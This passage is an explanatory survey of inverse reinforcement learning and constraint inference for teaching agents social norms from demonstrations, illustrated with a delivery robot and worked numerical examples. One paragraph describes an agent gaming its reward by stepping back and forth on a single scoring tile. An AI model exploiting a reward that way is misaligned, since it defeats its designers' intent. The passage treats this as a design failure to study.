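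The demonstrators were poor drivers too. The altruistic one never reached its destination and still collided in 29% of runs, so a high angle in the reward produced neither safe nor useful driving. Koev also planned to mix in a minority of deliberately dangerous drivers but ran out of time, so the experiments show that the method can choose between driving styles, but not that it can exclude bad ones.

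### A separate policy for the rules

A designer may already have a good reward for the task and need demonstrations only for the norms. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) trains two policies and tests the approach on Pac-Man. One policy maximises the task reward, and the other maximises a reward that IRL infers from demonstrations of rule-abiding behaviour.

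At each step, a third program called the orchestrator chooses which policy to follow. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that chooses among a few options based on the situation and then observes the result of its choice. It estimates how well each policy will do and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a plausible value for each policy and follows the one with the higher value, so it keeps trying a policy whose estimate is uncertain. It learns from a weighted average of the task reward and the inferred reward, and the designer sets the weight.

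The designer can see which policy was in control at any moment, but not why that policy chose its action. Noothigattu and colleagues also point out that demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at earning reward, so always following the rule-abiding policy would miss opportunities to earn reward.

But the orchestrator can only choose between the top-ranked actions of the two policies. Suppose the delivery robot's inferred reward is −6 for walking between the speakers, −1 for the long route, which passes a quiet reading room, and 0 for declining. The task policy takes the short route and the rule-abiding policy declines. If we add the task and inferred rewards with equal weight, the short route scores 16 − 6 = 10, the long route 12 − 1 = 11 and declining 0. The long route is the best compromise, but the orchestrator can't choose it because neither policy ranks it first.

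### Asking how to weigh the demonstrators

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines rewards instead of policies. It first learns one reward per demonstrator by running adversarial IRL separately on each demonstrator's recordings. It then divides each reward by the size of the return that its imitation policy earns, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. The agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards and any task reward.

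To find the weights $w$, the program shows somebody two of the agent's runs, $A$ and $B$, and asks which is better. If $r(A)$ lists the total of each reward over run $A$, the model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot r(A)}}{e^{w\cdot r(A)} + e^{w\cdot r(B)}}$$

Suppose one demonstrator helps people and another cleans floors, and that the right weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). Run $A$ scores 2 on helping and 0 on cleaning, and run $B$ scores 0 on helping and 2 on cleaning. If the manager prefers $A$, the first set of weights becomes 3.3 times as likely as the second, and the average weight on helping rises from 0.5 to 0.66. A second such answer raises it to 0.75. After each answer, the agent continues training with the new average weights.

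The program chooses pairs of runs for which either answer should rule out many of the remaining weights. As written, the formula also gives the highest possible score to two identical runs, although comparing them would teach the program nothing. In practice, the chosen pairs still worked better than random ones.

In the first test, an agent on a small grid could escort six lost people to safety or operate a fire extinguisher. The task reward covered only the fire, and 50 simulated demonstrations covered only the rescues. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A second agent, which learned its whole reward from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps on the fire. This second agent had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so the comparison mostly shows how much those two helped.

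In the second test, the agent could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, but didn't have time to do all of this work. The two demonstrators disagreed on what to prioritize. One helped people and the other cleaned, though both avoided stepping on vases. With 25 questions per run, Peschl and colleagues could steer the agent to a wide range of ratios between the three jobs. The agent broke more vases when deliveries had a larger weight, because the task reward didn't include vases.

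They then removed the delivery reward and answered every question in favour of the run that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Their theorem helps explain this. With weights that add up to 1, the best policy is the one with the smallest weighted average divergence from the demonstrators' behaviour. In a world without randomness, this policy gives each run a probability proportional to the product of the demonstrators' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If both demonstrators break a vase in 1% of runs and nothing else differs, the combined rate is 1% whatever the weights. But if one of them breaks a vase in half of all runs, equal weights give about 9%, and hostile answers could push the rate to 50%. The protection therefore covers only norms that every demonstrator follows.

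MORAL also requires each recording to be labelled with the person it came from, and one person answers all the questions. If that person is the building manager, she alone settles the disagreement between the helper and the cleaner. In these experiments a program gave the answers, and when 10% of them were random, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely. Peschl and colleagues also found that training a new agent on the learned rewards reduced performance, so these rewards were less reusable than IRL rewards are supposed to be.

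### Customs that depend on the place and the moment

Some disagreements come from pooling people who follow different local rules. Suppose the delivery robot meets oncoming people in a corridor and can keep to the left, the middle or the right. Everyone keeps right in the north office and left in the south office. In pooled recordings, the average position is the middle, where nobody walks. A maximum entropy model whose only feature is this position gives it zero weight, so the robot chooses all three positions equally often and heads straight at people in a third of meetings.

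Adding the distance from the middle as a feature stops this, because people always stay away from the middle. But the robot now picks a side at random and is wrong half the time in either office. If the designer uses only recordings from the north office, the robot always picks the correct side there and the wrong side in the south office. An overall success rate of 50% could come from either mistake, so the designer should look at the results for each office separately. Baghi and Dudek's tests on a quieter pavement changed the crowding, which is a milder challenge than a change in custom.

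One remedy is to record the context of each demonstration and learn which norm applies when. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues learn several reward functions and an activation function, a neural network that estimates how much each reward matters in the current context. In their cocktail-party simulation, a waiter should go to guests who want something and avoid disturbing the others. A single reward for being near a guest would average these two opposite requirements.

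Keeping the context separate also reduces computation. If each of five guests may or may not want a drink, there are 32 possible combinations. Including these in the state makes each planning pass take about 32², or 1,024, times as much computation, whereas using ten separate reward functions makes it take only 10 times as much.

In a harder simulation, a supply car must reach a marathon runner who stops for a break but stay away if the runner passes through. With one supply location, all four algorithms that Guo and colleagues tested learned to help, but two standard IRL methods did not learn when to stay away. With five locations, only the new method and Bayesian IRL were fast enough to compare, and the new method was better at helping while rarely interrupting. The researchers could measure actual compliance because they had written the norms and generated all 500 demonstrations themselves.

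The method assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the context. A robot that can close a door to create an exception breaks this assumption.

People also follow norms about sharing, which can be hard to distinguish from personal preferences. In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built simulated agents that assumed others pursue their own desires but mostly comply with a shared set of rules. A newcomer could infer the rules, including ones for managing a shared resource, by watching others follow and break them. Groups that began with different beliefs about the rules could also converge on the same ones.

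For example, several robots may share a charger, and a new robot has to infer whether there is a rule to leave at 80% charge. Suppose robots would leave at 80% about 95% of the time if there were a rule, and 50% of the time otherwise. Seeing five robots leave at 80% multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 25, and seeing one more stay longer reduces that factor to about 2.5. If the robots rarely needed more than 80%, they would leave just as often without a rule, so the new robot would learn nothing from watching them. To find evidence of a rule, it has to see robots leave when they could use more charge.

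## Inferring what is forbidden from what experts avoid

People who carry parcels around a conversation give up reward, as does a robot that leaves the charger early. They earn 12 points on the long route instead of the 16 available. The known reward doesn't explain their choice, but a ban on walking between the speakers would.

Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, looks for the bans or limits that best explain experts' choices. It takes the task reward as given because, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether somebody is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Anwar, Malik and colleagues argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that designers can often write a simple reward for the task, but that listing what to avoid is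 hard.

### Finding the most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum entropy model, in which each extra point of return makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. A set of bans $C$ removes some routes from the model and leaves the returns of the others unchanged. The probability of $N$ recorded routes is then

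$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}^C(\xi), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi} e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}^C(\xi)$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the return of route $\xi$, and $\mathbb{1}^C(\xi)$ is 1 if the route breaks no ban and 0 if it does. A ban that any recorded route breaks makes the whole product zero. All other bans leave the product unchanged and affect only $Z(C)$. The most likely ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the model without removing a route that somebody took.

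Suppose all ten people take the long route. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions differ from the recorded behaviour.

| Banned | $Z(C)$ | Probability of the long route | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,048,866 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Declining | 9,048,865 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Crossing | 162,756 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
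| Crossing and declining | 162,755 | 1 | 0 |

Ten long routes in a row are almost certain if crossing is banned, but have a probability of about 4 in a billion billion if it is allowed.

The last row fits best, because nobody declined a delivery either. If the program can choose any combination of bans, it will always ban everything that nobody did. A robot with the bans in the last row would have to accept the 30-step delivery that loses 10 points.

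To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry consider bans on one state, action or feature at a time. Their program adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold, such as 0.1. For the robot, the ban on crossing reduces the divergence by 4.02 and the ban on declining reduces it by 0.000006, so the program stops after one ban. Finding the best set of bans is NP-hard, but this step-by-step search always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

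The robot's program still can't identify which cell to ban, because everybody who crosses the short corridor passes through all three of its cells, and banning any one of them gives the same numbers. Recordings of people delivering to an office beside the first cell would rule out that cell as the forbidden one.

In a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the program found bans that matched the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the agent had no reason to go that way. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred bans fitted the data closely, but many were false.

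Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle, so that it would reflect how people really walk. The program then detected the obstacle from the walks around it. It banned only enough of the obstacle's cells to make visits to the rest unlikely, and it also banned three cells that were free.

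### A neural network instead of a list

A robot that moves continuously has too many states to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a value near 1 for a permitted step and near 0 for a forbidden one. The value of a whole run is the product over its steps. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big]$$

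where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy under the current bans. The update raises the network's output for steps that experts take and lowers it for steps that the policy takes. Where both do the same thing, the two effects cancel.

The program alternates between training the policy and updating the network. In the first round the delivery robot crosses, and the output for crossing falls because nobody in the data crosses. The retrained robot goes around, as people do, so the updates stop. The output for declining never falls much, because a policy that maximises the reward rarely declines. An extra term in the objective penalises outputs below 1, which also limits the number of bans.

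Anwar and colleagues first tested this on a track that an agent was meant to circle clockwise, earning 3 points for each golden tile. An agent with only this reward stepped back and forth on one tile, much like the circling bicycle. When the agent also had constraints learned from an expert that went around the track, it went around too. In two further tests, simulated robots reached the expert's level when they had to stay out of a region behind their starting point, although moving backwards was easier for them.

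A simpler method, adapted from adversarial imitation, did equally well in these tests. But when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints from a four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs, and to a simple robot that moves as a point, only their own method reached expert level. With the adversarial method's constraints, the robots committed no violations, yet they earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints and had their runs cut short for it. The adversarial method had apparently banned far too much. This didn't show on the original robot, which only needed to go where the expert went.

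### Experts who sometimes break the rule

Suppose one person in ten now crosses. These data have zero probability under a ban on crossing, so Scobee and Sastry's program rejects the ban and the robot crosses every time. A single crossing in 1,000 recordings would have the same effect. This is the method's most serious weakness for social norms, because people occasionally break nearly all of them.

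Soft constraints allow some violations, but researchers use the term for two different things. In 2021, Arie Glazier and colleagues learned soft constraints as penalties added to the known reward. The earlier robot calculation, which gave a penalty of 6.2 when nine in ten people go around, is an example of this.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* instead infers a constraint on expected cost, fixing the limit and learning only the cost function. Suppose the limit is 1 per delivery. The program first trains a policy, which always crosses, and then raises the cost of crossing as far as it can while keeping the experts' average cost within the limit. The experts cross on 10% of deliveries, so the cost of a crossing rises to 10. A robot with this cost can cross on at most 10% of deliveries, and it crosses that often because crossing increases its reward.

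So the same recordings produce a robot that never crosses if the designer uses the penalty, which treats people's crossings as mistakes, or one that crosses on every tenth delivery if the designer uses the limit, which treats them as acceptable. If all the crossings happened during fire alarms, both interpretations are wrong, and the designer should add the alarm to the state and infer a separate ban for ordinary days.

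Experts also break rules by accident. In 2021, David McPherson and colleagues extended the method to uncertain outcomes by banning an action only if its probability of leading to a forbidden state exceeds a threshold. If people accidentally ran over a foot on 1% of crossings, that would then not rule out a ban on running over feet.

### Benchmarks

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual tests in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In grid worlds, researchers hide obstacles and check whether an algorithm finds them. With simulated robots, they add a rule such as a speed limit or a forbidden region, generate demonstrations that obey it, and hide the rule from the learner. The most realistic test puts a simulated car in traffic recorded on German motorways, where it has to stay below 40 metres per second and at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

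According to the survey, algorithms that allow for uncertain outcomes do better in grid worlds with random transitions than algorithms that don't. One algorithm that trains against disturbances did best when researchers added random or adversarial noise to simulated robots. Learning from a fixed dataset without a simulator was unstable and depended heavily on the training settings and on the mix of good and bad runs in the data.

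In all these tests, somebody wrote the rule first. That makes the score easy to calculate, but the method is meant for rules that nobody can write down. The 20-metre gap in the motorway test is half a second of driving at 40 metres per second, which no careful driver would accept, yet it is far too much in a traffic jam. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed distance can be too cautious or dangerously lax, and that most existing methods learn only fixed constraints. They also found little evidence on whether learned constraints work on real machines.

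### Forbidden, useless or out of reach

People may avoid a place because it is forbidden, useless to them, or out of reach. The model can identify a useless place if the reward is correct. The table compares four options that nobody took in ten deliveries, each as the only alternative to the 12-point long route.

| Option nobody took | Return in the model | How strongly ten deliveries favour a ban |
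|---|---|---|
| Walking between two speakers | 16 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| Using the short corridor when it is empty, because everyone wants coffee from the machine on the long route | 16 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| A shortcut through a door that people can't open | 17 | 6 × 10²¹ to 1 |
| A 14-step route through a storeroom | 6 | 1.03 to 1 |

The storeroom doesn't lead to a false ban, because the model expects people to avoid it anyway. The coffee machine does, and that ban appears as well supported as the true one. The ban on the locked door has the strongest support. Scobee and Sastry count physical limits as constraints, so they wouldn't consider this ban an error, but a robot that can open the door doesn't need it.

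More recordings of the same deliveries make these mistakes worse, since every further trip multiplies the odds in their favor by at least 55. To correct them, the designer has to change the situation, for example by moving the coffee machine for a week or giving people a key to the door. If people then use the empty corridor and the shortcut but still avoid the speakers, only the ban on crossing remains.

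Different jobs have a similar effect, because they give people reasons to go to different places. In 2023, Konwoo Kim and colleagues proposed inferring one constraint from several tasks with different rewards. Each task can show that some places are allowed when the other tasks leave this in doubt. For example, if one courier has to fetch boxes from the storeroom, the storeroom can't be forbidden. But the coffee machine would also mislead this method if it attracted people on every job.

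In 2024, David Lindner and colleagues took a more cautious approach for cases where the experts' rewards are unknown. They treat a policy as safe only if its average features are a mixture of those the experts have shown. Suppose one courier averages 8 steps per delivery and another 12, and neither ever crosses. A robot that averages 10 steps without crossing counts as safe, but one that finds a harmless 7-step route does not. Liu and colleagues warn that such a rule can perform very poorly on new tasks.

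### How sure to be before allowing something

A place with few recorded visits could be safe or unsafe, and a single estimate doesn't show this uncertainty. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method learns a probability distribution for how permissible a run is and uses a low point of that distribution instead of its average. At the chosen confidence level, the resulting constraint should be at least as strict as the true one.

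For example, a Beta(2, 1) distribution has an average of 0.67 but a 5% point of 0.22, meaning that 5% of the distribution lies below 0.22. With more evidence, the distribution might be Beta(20, 1), with an average of 0.95 and a 5% point of 0.86. A designer who wants 95% confidence would use the 5% points, so the robot avoids the doubtful run and accepts the familiar one. If too many runs turn out doubtful, she needs more demonstrations. This caution rules out some useful routes, which is reasonable where wrongly allowing a route could injure somebody and wrongly forbidding one only delays a parcel.

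Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to judging whole runs. If every step of a 30-step route has a 95% chance of being permissible, the product is only 0.21, so the agent may reject an acceptable route. The agent can also favor a doubtful one. If the network gives crossing a value of 0.5, this halves the short route's weight, but the route's 4 extra points multiply the weight by 55, so it is still 27 times as likely as the safe route.

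Their algorithm, SafeQIL, therefore evaluates individual steps. The agent receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere. Training also limits the value of unfamiliar states, using the nearest demonstrated state as a guide. An agent that has strayed can still gain by returning to familiar states, whereas a method that judges whole runs would already have rejected this one. Papadopoulos and Vouros report advantages over earlier methods on benchmark tasks. However, they don't try to recover the constraint itself, and the agent still treats harmless states as potentially unsafe if no expert needed to visit them.

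### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating method learns what is forbidden by letting a policy do it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among people. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only recordings of safe behaviour. They train a model of how the system moves and use it to generate runs that stay close to the recorded ones but would have earned more reward. The expert presumably avoided these runs because they were forbidden, so they serve as examples of violations.

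Zhang and colleagues combine this with a condition from optimisation theory. If an expert stops at a point where going further would increase the reward, a constraint must be holding the expert back. Suppose couriers always pass a seated person at 1.2 metres, although a closer path would be shorter. The method then places the boundary at 1.2 metres and classes a path at 1 metre as forbidden. In simulated robot control, Zhang and colleagues report safer policies than those produced by earlier methods for fixed datasets. The inference depends on couriers passing as close as they are allowed to. If they keep 1.2 metres out of habit when 0.8 would be fine, the robot will wrongly learn 1.2 metres as the limit.

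Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use inferred constraints to build a safety filter. A control barrier function $B$ is positive in the safe region, and the filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while ensuring that

$$\dot{B} + \alpha B \ge 0$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes. If $B$ is the distance to a staircase and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at half a metre it may do only 0.25.

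Training such a function normally requires examples labelled safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai get the labels by comparing the experts with a reference controller that ignores safety, and they label states as unsafe if the controller would visit them but the experts avoid them. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, their filter beat two earlier methods that work from the demonstrations without this comparison, and did about as well as a filter trained with the true labels. The experts in these tests were generated from known barrier functions, so they deviated from the controller only for safety. Yang and Sibai note that if experts deviate for other reasons, the filter will also ban safe states.

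### Taking a ban to a new task

A ban and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead an agent to act differently in a new environment. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path earns 10 points, the next one earns 9, and experts always take the second. A ban on the shortest path explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 points. If the second path earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, which still earns 8.5, while an agent with the ban continues to avoid it.

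This favours the ban only when nothing should override the requirement, but some things should override the norm about conversations. Ten polite deliveries with a 4-step detour don't show what people would do if the only detour took 30 steps.

The ban also has to refer to something that means the same in the new place. For example, a ban on being "between two people talking" still applies in another building, but a ban on "the second cell of the short corridor" does not. Anwar and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they moved constraints to the point robot. Because it has no legs, they had to retrain the network on the robot's position alone.

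Even a well-described ban can depend on the physical traits of the robot used in the demonstrations. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure itself. For example, experts steering a robot with weak brakes avoid a steep ramp entirely, so the inferred ban covers the ramp as well as the crash at the bottom. A robot with better brakes could use the ramp safely. A heavier robot might also need to avoid gentler slopes, which the inferred ban doesn't cover.

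## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and how to act on an uncertain reward

A reward inferred from demonstrations can fail outside the setting where they were recorded, and recording more of them doesn't always help. Several rewards may fit the same behaviour, however much of it the designer records. The designer's model of how people make mistakes may also be wrong. And behaviour may not reveal everything that matters for a norm, such as people's reasons for following it.

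### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose the long route in the robot's building has windows. Staff can't decline a delivery, and they take the long route 9 times in 10. If $p$ is the penalty for interrupting the two speakers and $w$ is a bonus for the view, the short route returns $16 - p$ and the long one $12 + w$. The maximum entropy model then requires

$$p + w = 4 + \ln 9 \approx 6.2$$

"Dislikes interrupting" and "likes windows" fit equally well, as does any split between them. They disagree in a second building, where the windows are in the short corridor, next to the speakers:

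| Inferred reward | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes interrupting ($p = 6.2$) | 9.8 | 12 | Go around |
| Likes windows ($w = 6.2$) | 22.2 | 12 | Cross |
| Half of each | 16 | 12 | Cross |

In the first building, the two rewards differ by a potential-based term, so the same behaviour is best under both. The potential is −6.2 until the carrier has passed either the speakers or the windows, and 0 afterwards. Adding this term to "dislikes interrupting" cancels the penalty and gives 6.2 points at the windows. When the windows move, the two rewards no longer differ by a potential-based term.

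*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. If people always act optimally, their behaviour shows only which actions are best. If they make mistakes in the way the standard models assume, the frequency of each mistaken action also shows how much worse that action is. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable, namely potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

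For example, suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten. A reward of −1 for every attempted step has the same average as a reward of −10 for a slip and 0 for a successful step, so we can't tell the two apart by watching the robot on this floor. But on a dry floor, where the wheels don't slip, the second reward is always 0, and the length of the route no longer matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward may depend on the outcome of an action, data from one environment leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change.

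The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result in the intended use. A designer who needs the robot only in the first building can pick either explanation.

With fixed transitions and starting conditions, an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to steps the expert never takes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite tables of states to much more general state and action spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to econometrics in 2002.

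*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy $\pi$:

$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right] + \nu_t(s)$$

Here $\nu$ can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. If we treat each route as one action that ends the run, the logarithms are −0.1 for the long route and −2.3 for the short one. Choosing $\nu = 12.1$ at the fork gives returns of 12 and 9.8, which match the "dislikes interrupting" reward. Choosing 18.3 gives 18.2 and 16, which match "likes windows". The paper narrows the choice by assuming sparsity and low rank. Sparsity would count against the half-and-half reward but wouldn't distinguish between the other two, since each adds a single term.

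The problem also occurs when people respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that observing one fixed pair of policies can be too little even when the learned reward only has to predict a player's best responses. For instance, if a robot always stops for pedestrians, recordings don't show what the pedestrians would do if it kept going.

### Separating values from mistakes

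Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper ambiguity. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

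Suppose all the staff go around the speakers. Each row of the table explains this perfectly:

| How staff plan | What staff want | What a competent robot does for them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly | Deliveries, short walks and no interruptions | Goes around |
| As badly as possible | The exact opposite | Declines every delivery |
| They ignore their reward | Nothing | Anything |
| One step at a time | To do exactly what they do | Copies them |

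Only the first explanation is sensible, and a natural way to try to select it is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program can also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two explanations consist of that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum. The second adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple.

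The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's values would need figures for every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this last step, that the sensible explanation is longer, and call it a conjecture. The other steps also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

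Varying the environment doesn't necessarily help identify the reward, because each planner can be defined for every environment. Observers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Modest assumptions of this kind can rule out the extreme cases. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would allow excludes the second row, and also the third, since people who want nothing can't do better than chance. Assuming that people's rewards depend on a few features, such as steps and interruptions, excludes the fourth. Few people would object to either assumption.

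It doesn't solve the problem of ordinary mistakes, though. Suppose 9 in 10 staff go around because they think both routes take 4 steps. The penalty that explains their choice is $\ln 9$, or 2.2, instead of 6.2. A robot that knows the real distances and serves this preference should cross, since crossing scores 13.8 and going around scores 12. Under either explanation, staff do far better than they would by wandering at random, and both explanations use the same two features.

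The designer could put up a sign with the real distances. If staff then start crossing, they had probably misjudged the long route. This inference assumes that better-informed choices are closer to what people want, which is another normative assumption, though a mild one. So modest assumptions can be enough if the designer knows which mistake to test for, but they offer less protection against biases nobody has thought of.

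In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the demonstrators' planner from data instead of assuming one. This inferred rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the decision-maker to find its preferences. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, her code could show which explanation is right, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody can yet read a person's preferences in this way.

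### Small errors in the model of people

A nearly correct model of people may not give a nearly correct reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from the standard models lead to wrong conclusions. They measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between two rewards that is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and can be as large as 1.

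Very different rewards can provably produce almost identical behaviour under any continuous behavioural model, including the standard noisy ones, so a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, there is also no guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

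Shaping is guaranteed to leave behavior unchanged only at the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose a reward gives 990 points for stepping between the speakers and takes away 1,000 on the next step out. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so a program that assumes 0.99 can include it without affecting how well the reward fits the demonstrations. With a factor of 0.98, it adds up to 10 points, enough to make an agent go out of its way to interrupt. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller difference in discounting would have the same effect. Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. If the program assumes that the wheels slip on one step in ten and the true rate is two in ten, a reward of −10 per slip means that each attempted step loses 2 points on average instead of 1.

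*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even the optimal policies may change. But these are worst cases over every reward that could fit. A designer who allowed only small penalties on a few features would exclude the 990-point payment. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may help, as long as the restriction doesn't also exclude the true one.

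They also found that the standard noisy models are robust to any error in how consistent people are assumed to be. If the program infers the whole reward, such an error multiplies everything by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the earlier calculation, the designer had already fixed the points for steps and deliveries, so halving the consistency changed only the penalty, raising it from 6.2 to 8.4.

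A good fit doesn't show that the model of people is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum entropy explanation. If people don't behave as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

### Reasons, timing and what people would have done

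In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) object to IRL as a source of norms even when the demonstrators behave well. When people judge conduct, they consider intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, calling a nurse and holding somebody's hand look different, but both can follow the norm of attending to a person in pain. Because a learned reward doesn't identify the norm behind an action, people would also find a robot trained this way hard to correct.

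Their simulated shop illustrates the problem with counterfactuals. A trinket is worth 60 points to an agent and costs 30, and getting caught stealing it carries a penalty of 100. Paying returns 30, ignoring a small time penalty, while stealing returns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50%, the agent always pays, and recordings of it look like those of an honest customer. If the chance is 20%, stealing returns 40, so the agent steals.

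*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested IRL on a norm that depends on past events. A robot should care for a patient only while it has the patient's consent. The patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, so the robot has to remember the last signal, but the state didn't include it. In 500 trials with 30 demonstrations each, a standard IRL method learned policies that did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

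The designer could fix this example by adding the patient's current consent to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues object that the designer must already know the norm to know which part of the past to record, and that if the state recorded everything, the robot would never visit the same state twice. They accept that a program could learn what to remember along with the reward, for instance with a recurrent neural network, though people might not be able to interpret the result.

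Kasenberg and colleagues' alternative, norm inference, looks for a temporal logic formula that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does. It then builds the memory that the formula needs. But somebody still has to choose the basic propositions, such as "consent given", just as somebody has to choose the features for IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues expected the search for the consent norm to take a long time and did not report running it, so their experiment shows that IRL failed but not that norm inference succeeds.

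The timing objection is therefore mostly about the choice of state, and defenders of IRL have a fair answer to it. The objection about reasons is harder to answer with better algorithms, because two people with different reasons may act identically in every recorded situation. Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the robot stores norms explicitly, learns some of them from instructions in ordinary language, and ranks them above the task reward, as Neufeld's norm-guided agent does. Such a robot can give the norm as its reason, but that norm may not be the one people had in mind.

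### Narrowing the candidates

The designer can separate the two explanations of the long route by recording deliveries in the second building. About 4 in 100,000 staff would take the long route there if they like windows, compared with 90% if they dislike interrupting. A single delivery by the long route would therefore favour "dislikes interrupting" by about 24,000 to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer to new environments, even if the data don't fully identify it, when the transition probabilities vary enough that their matrices are linearly independent.

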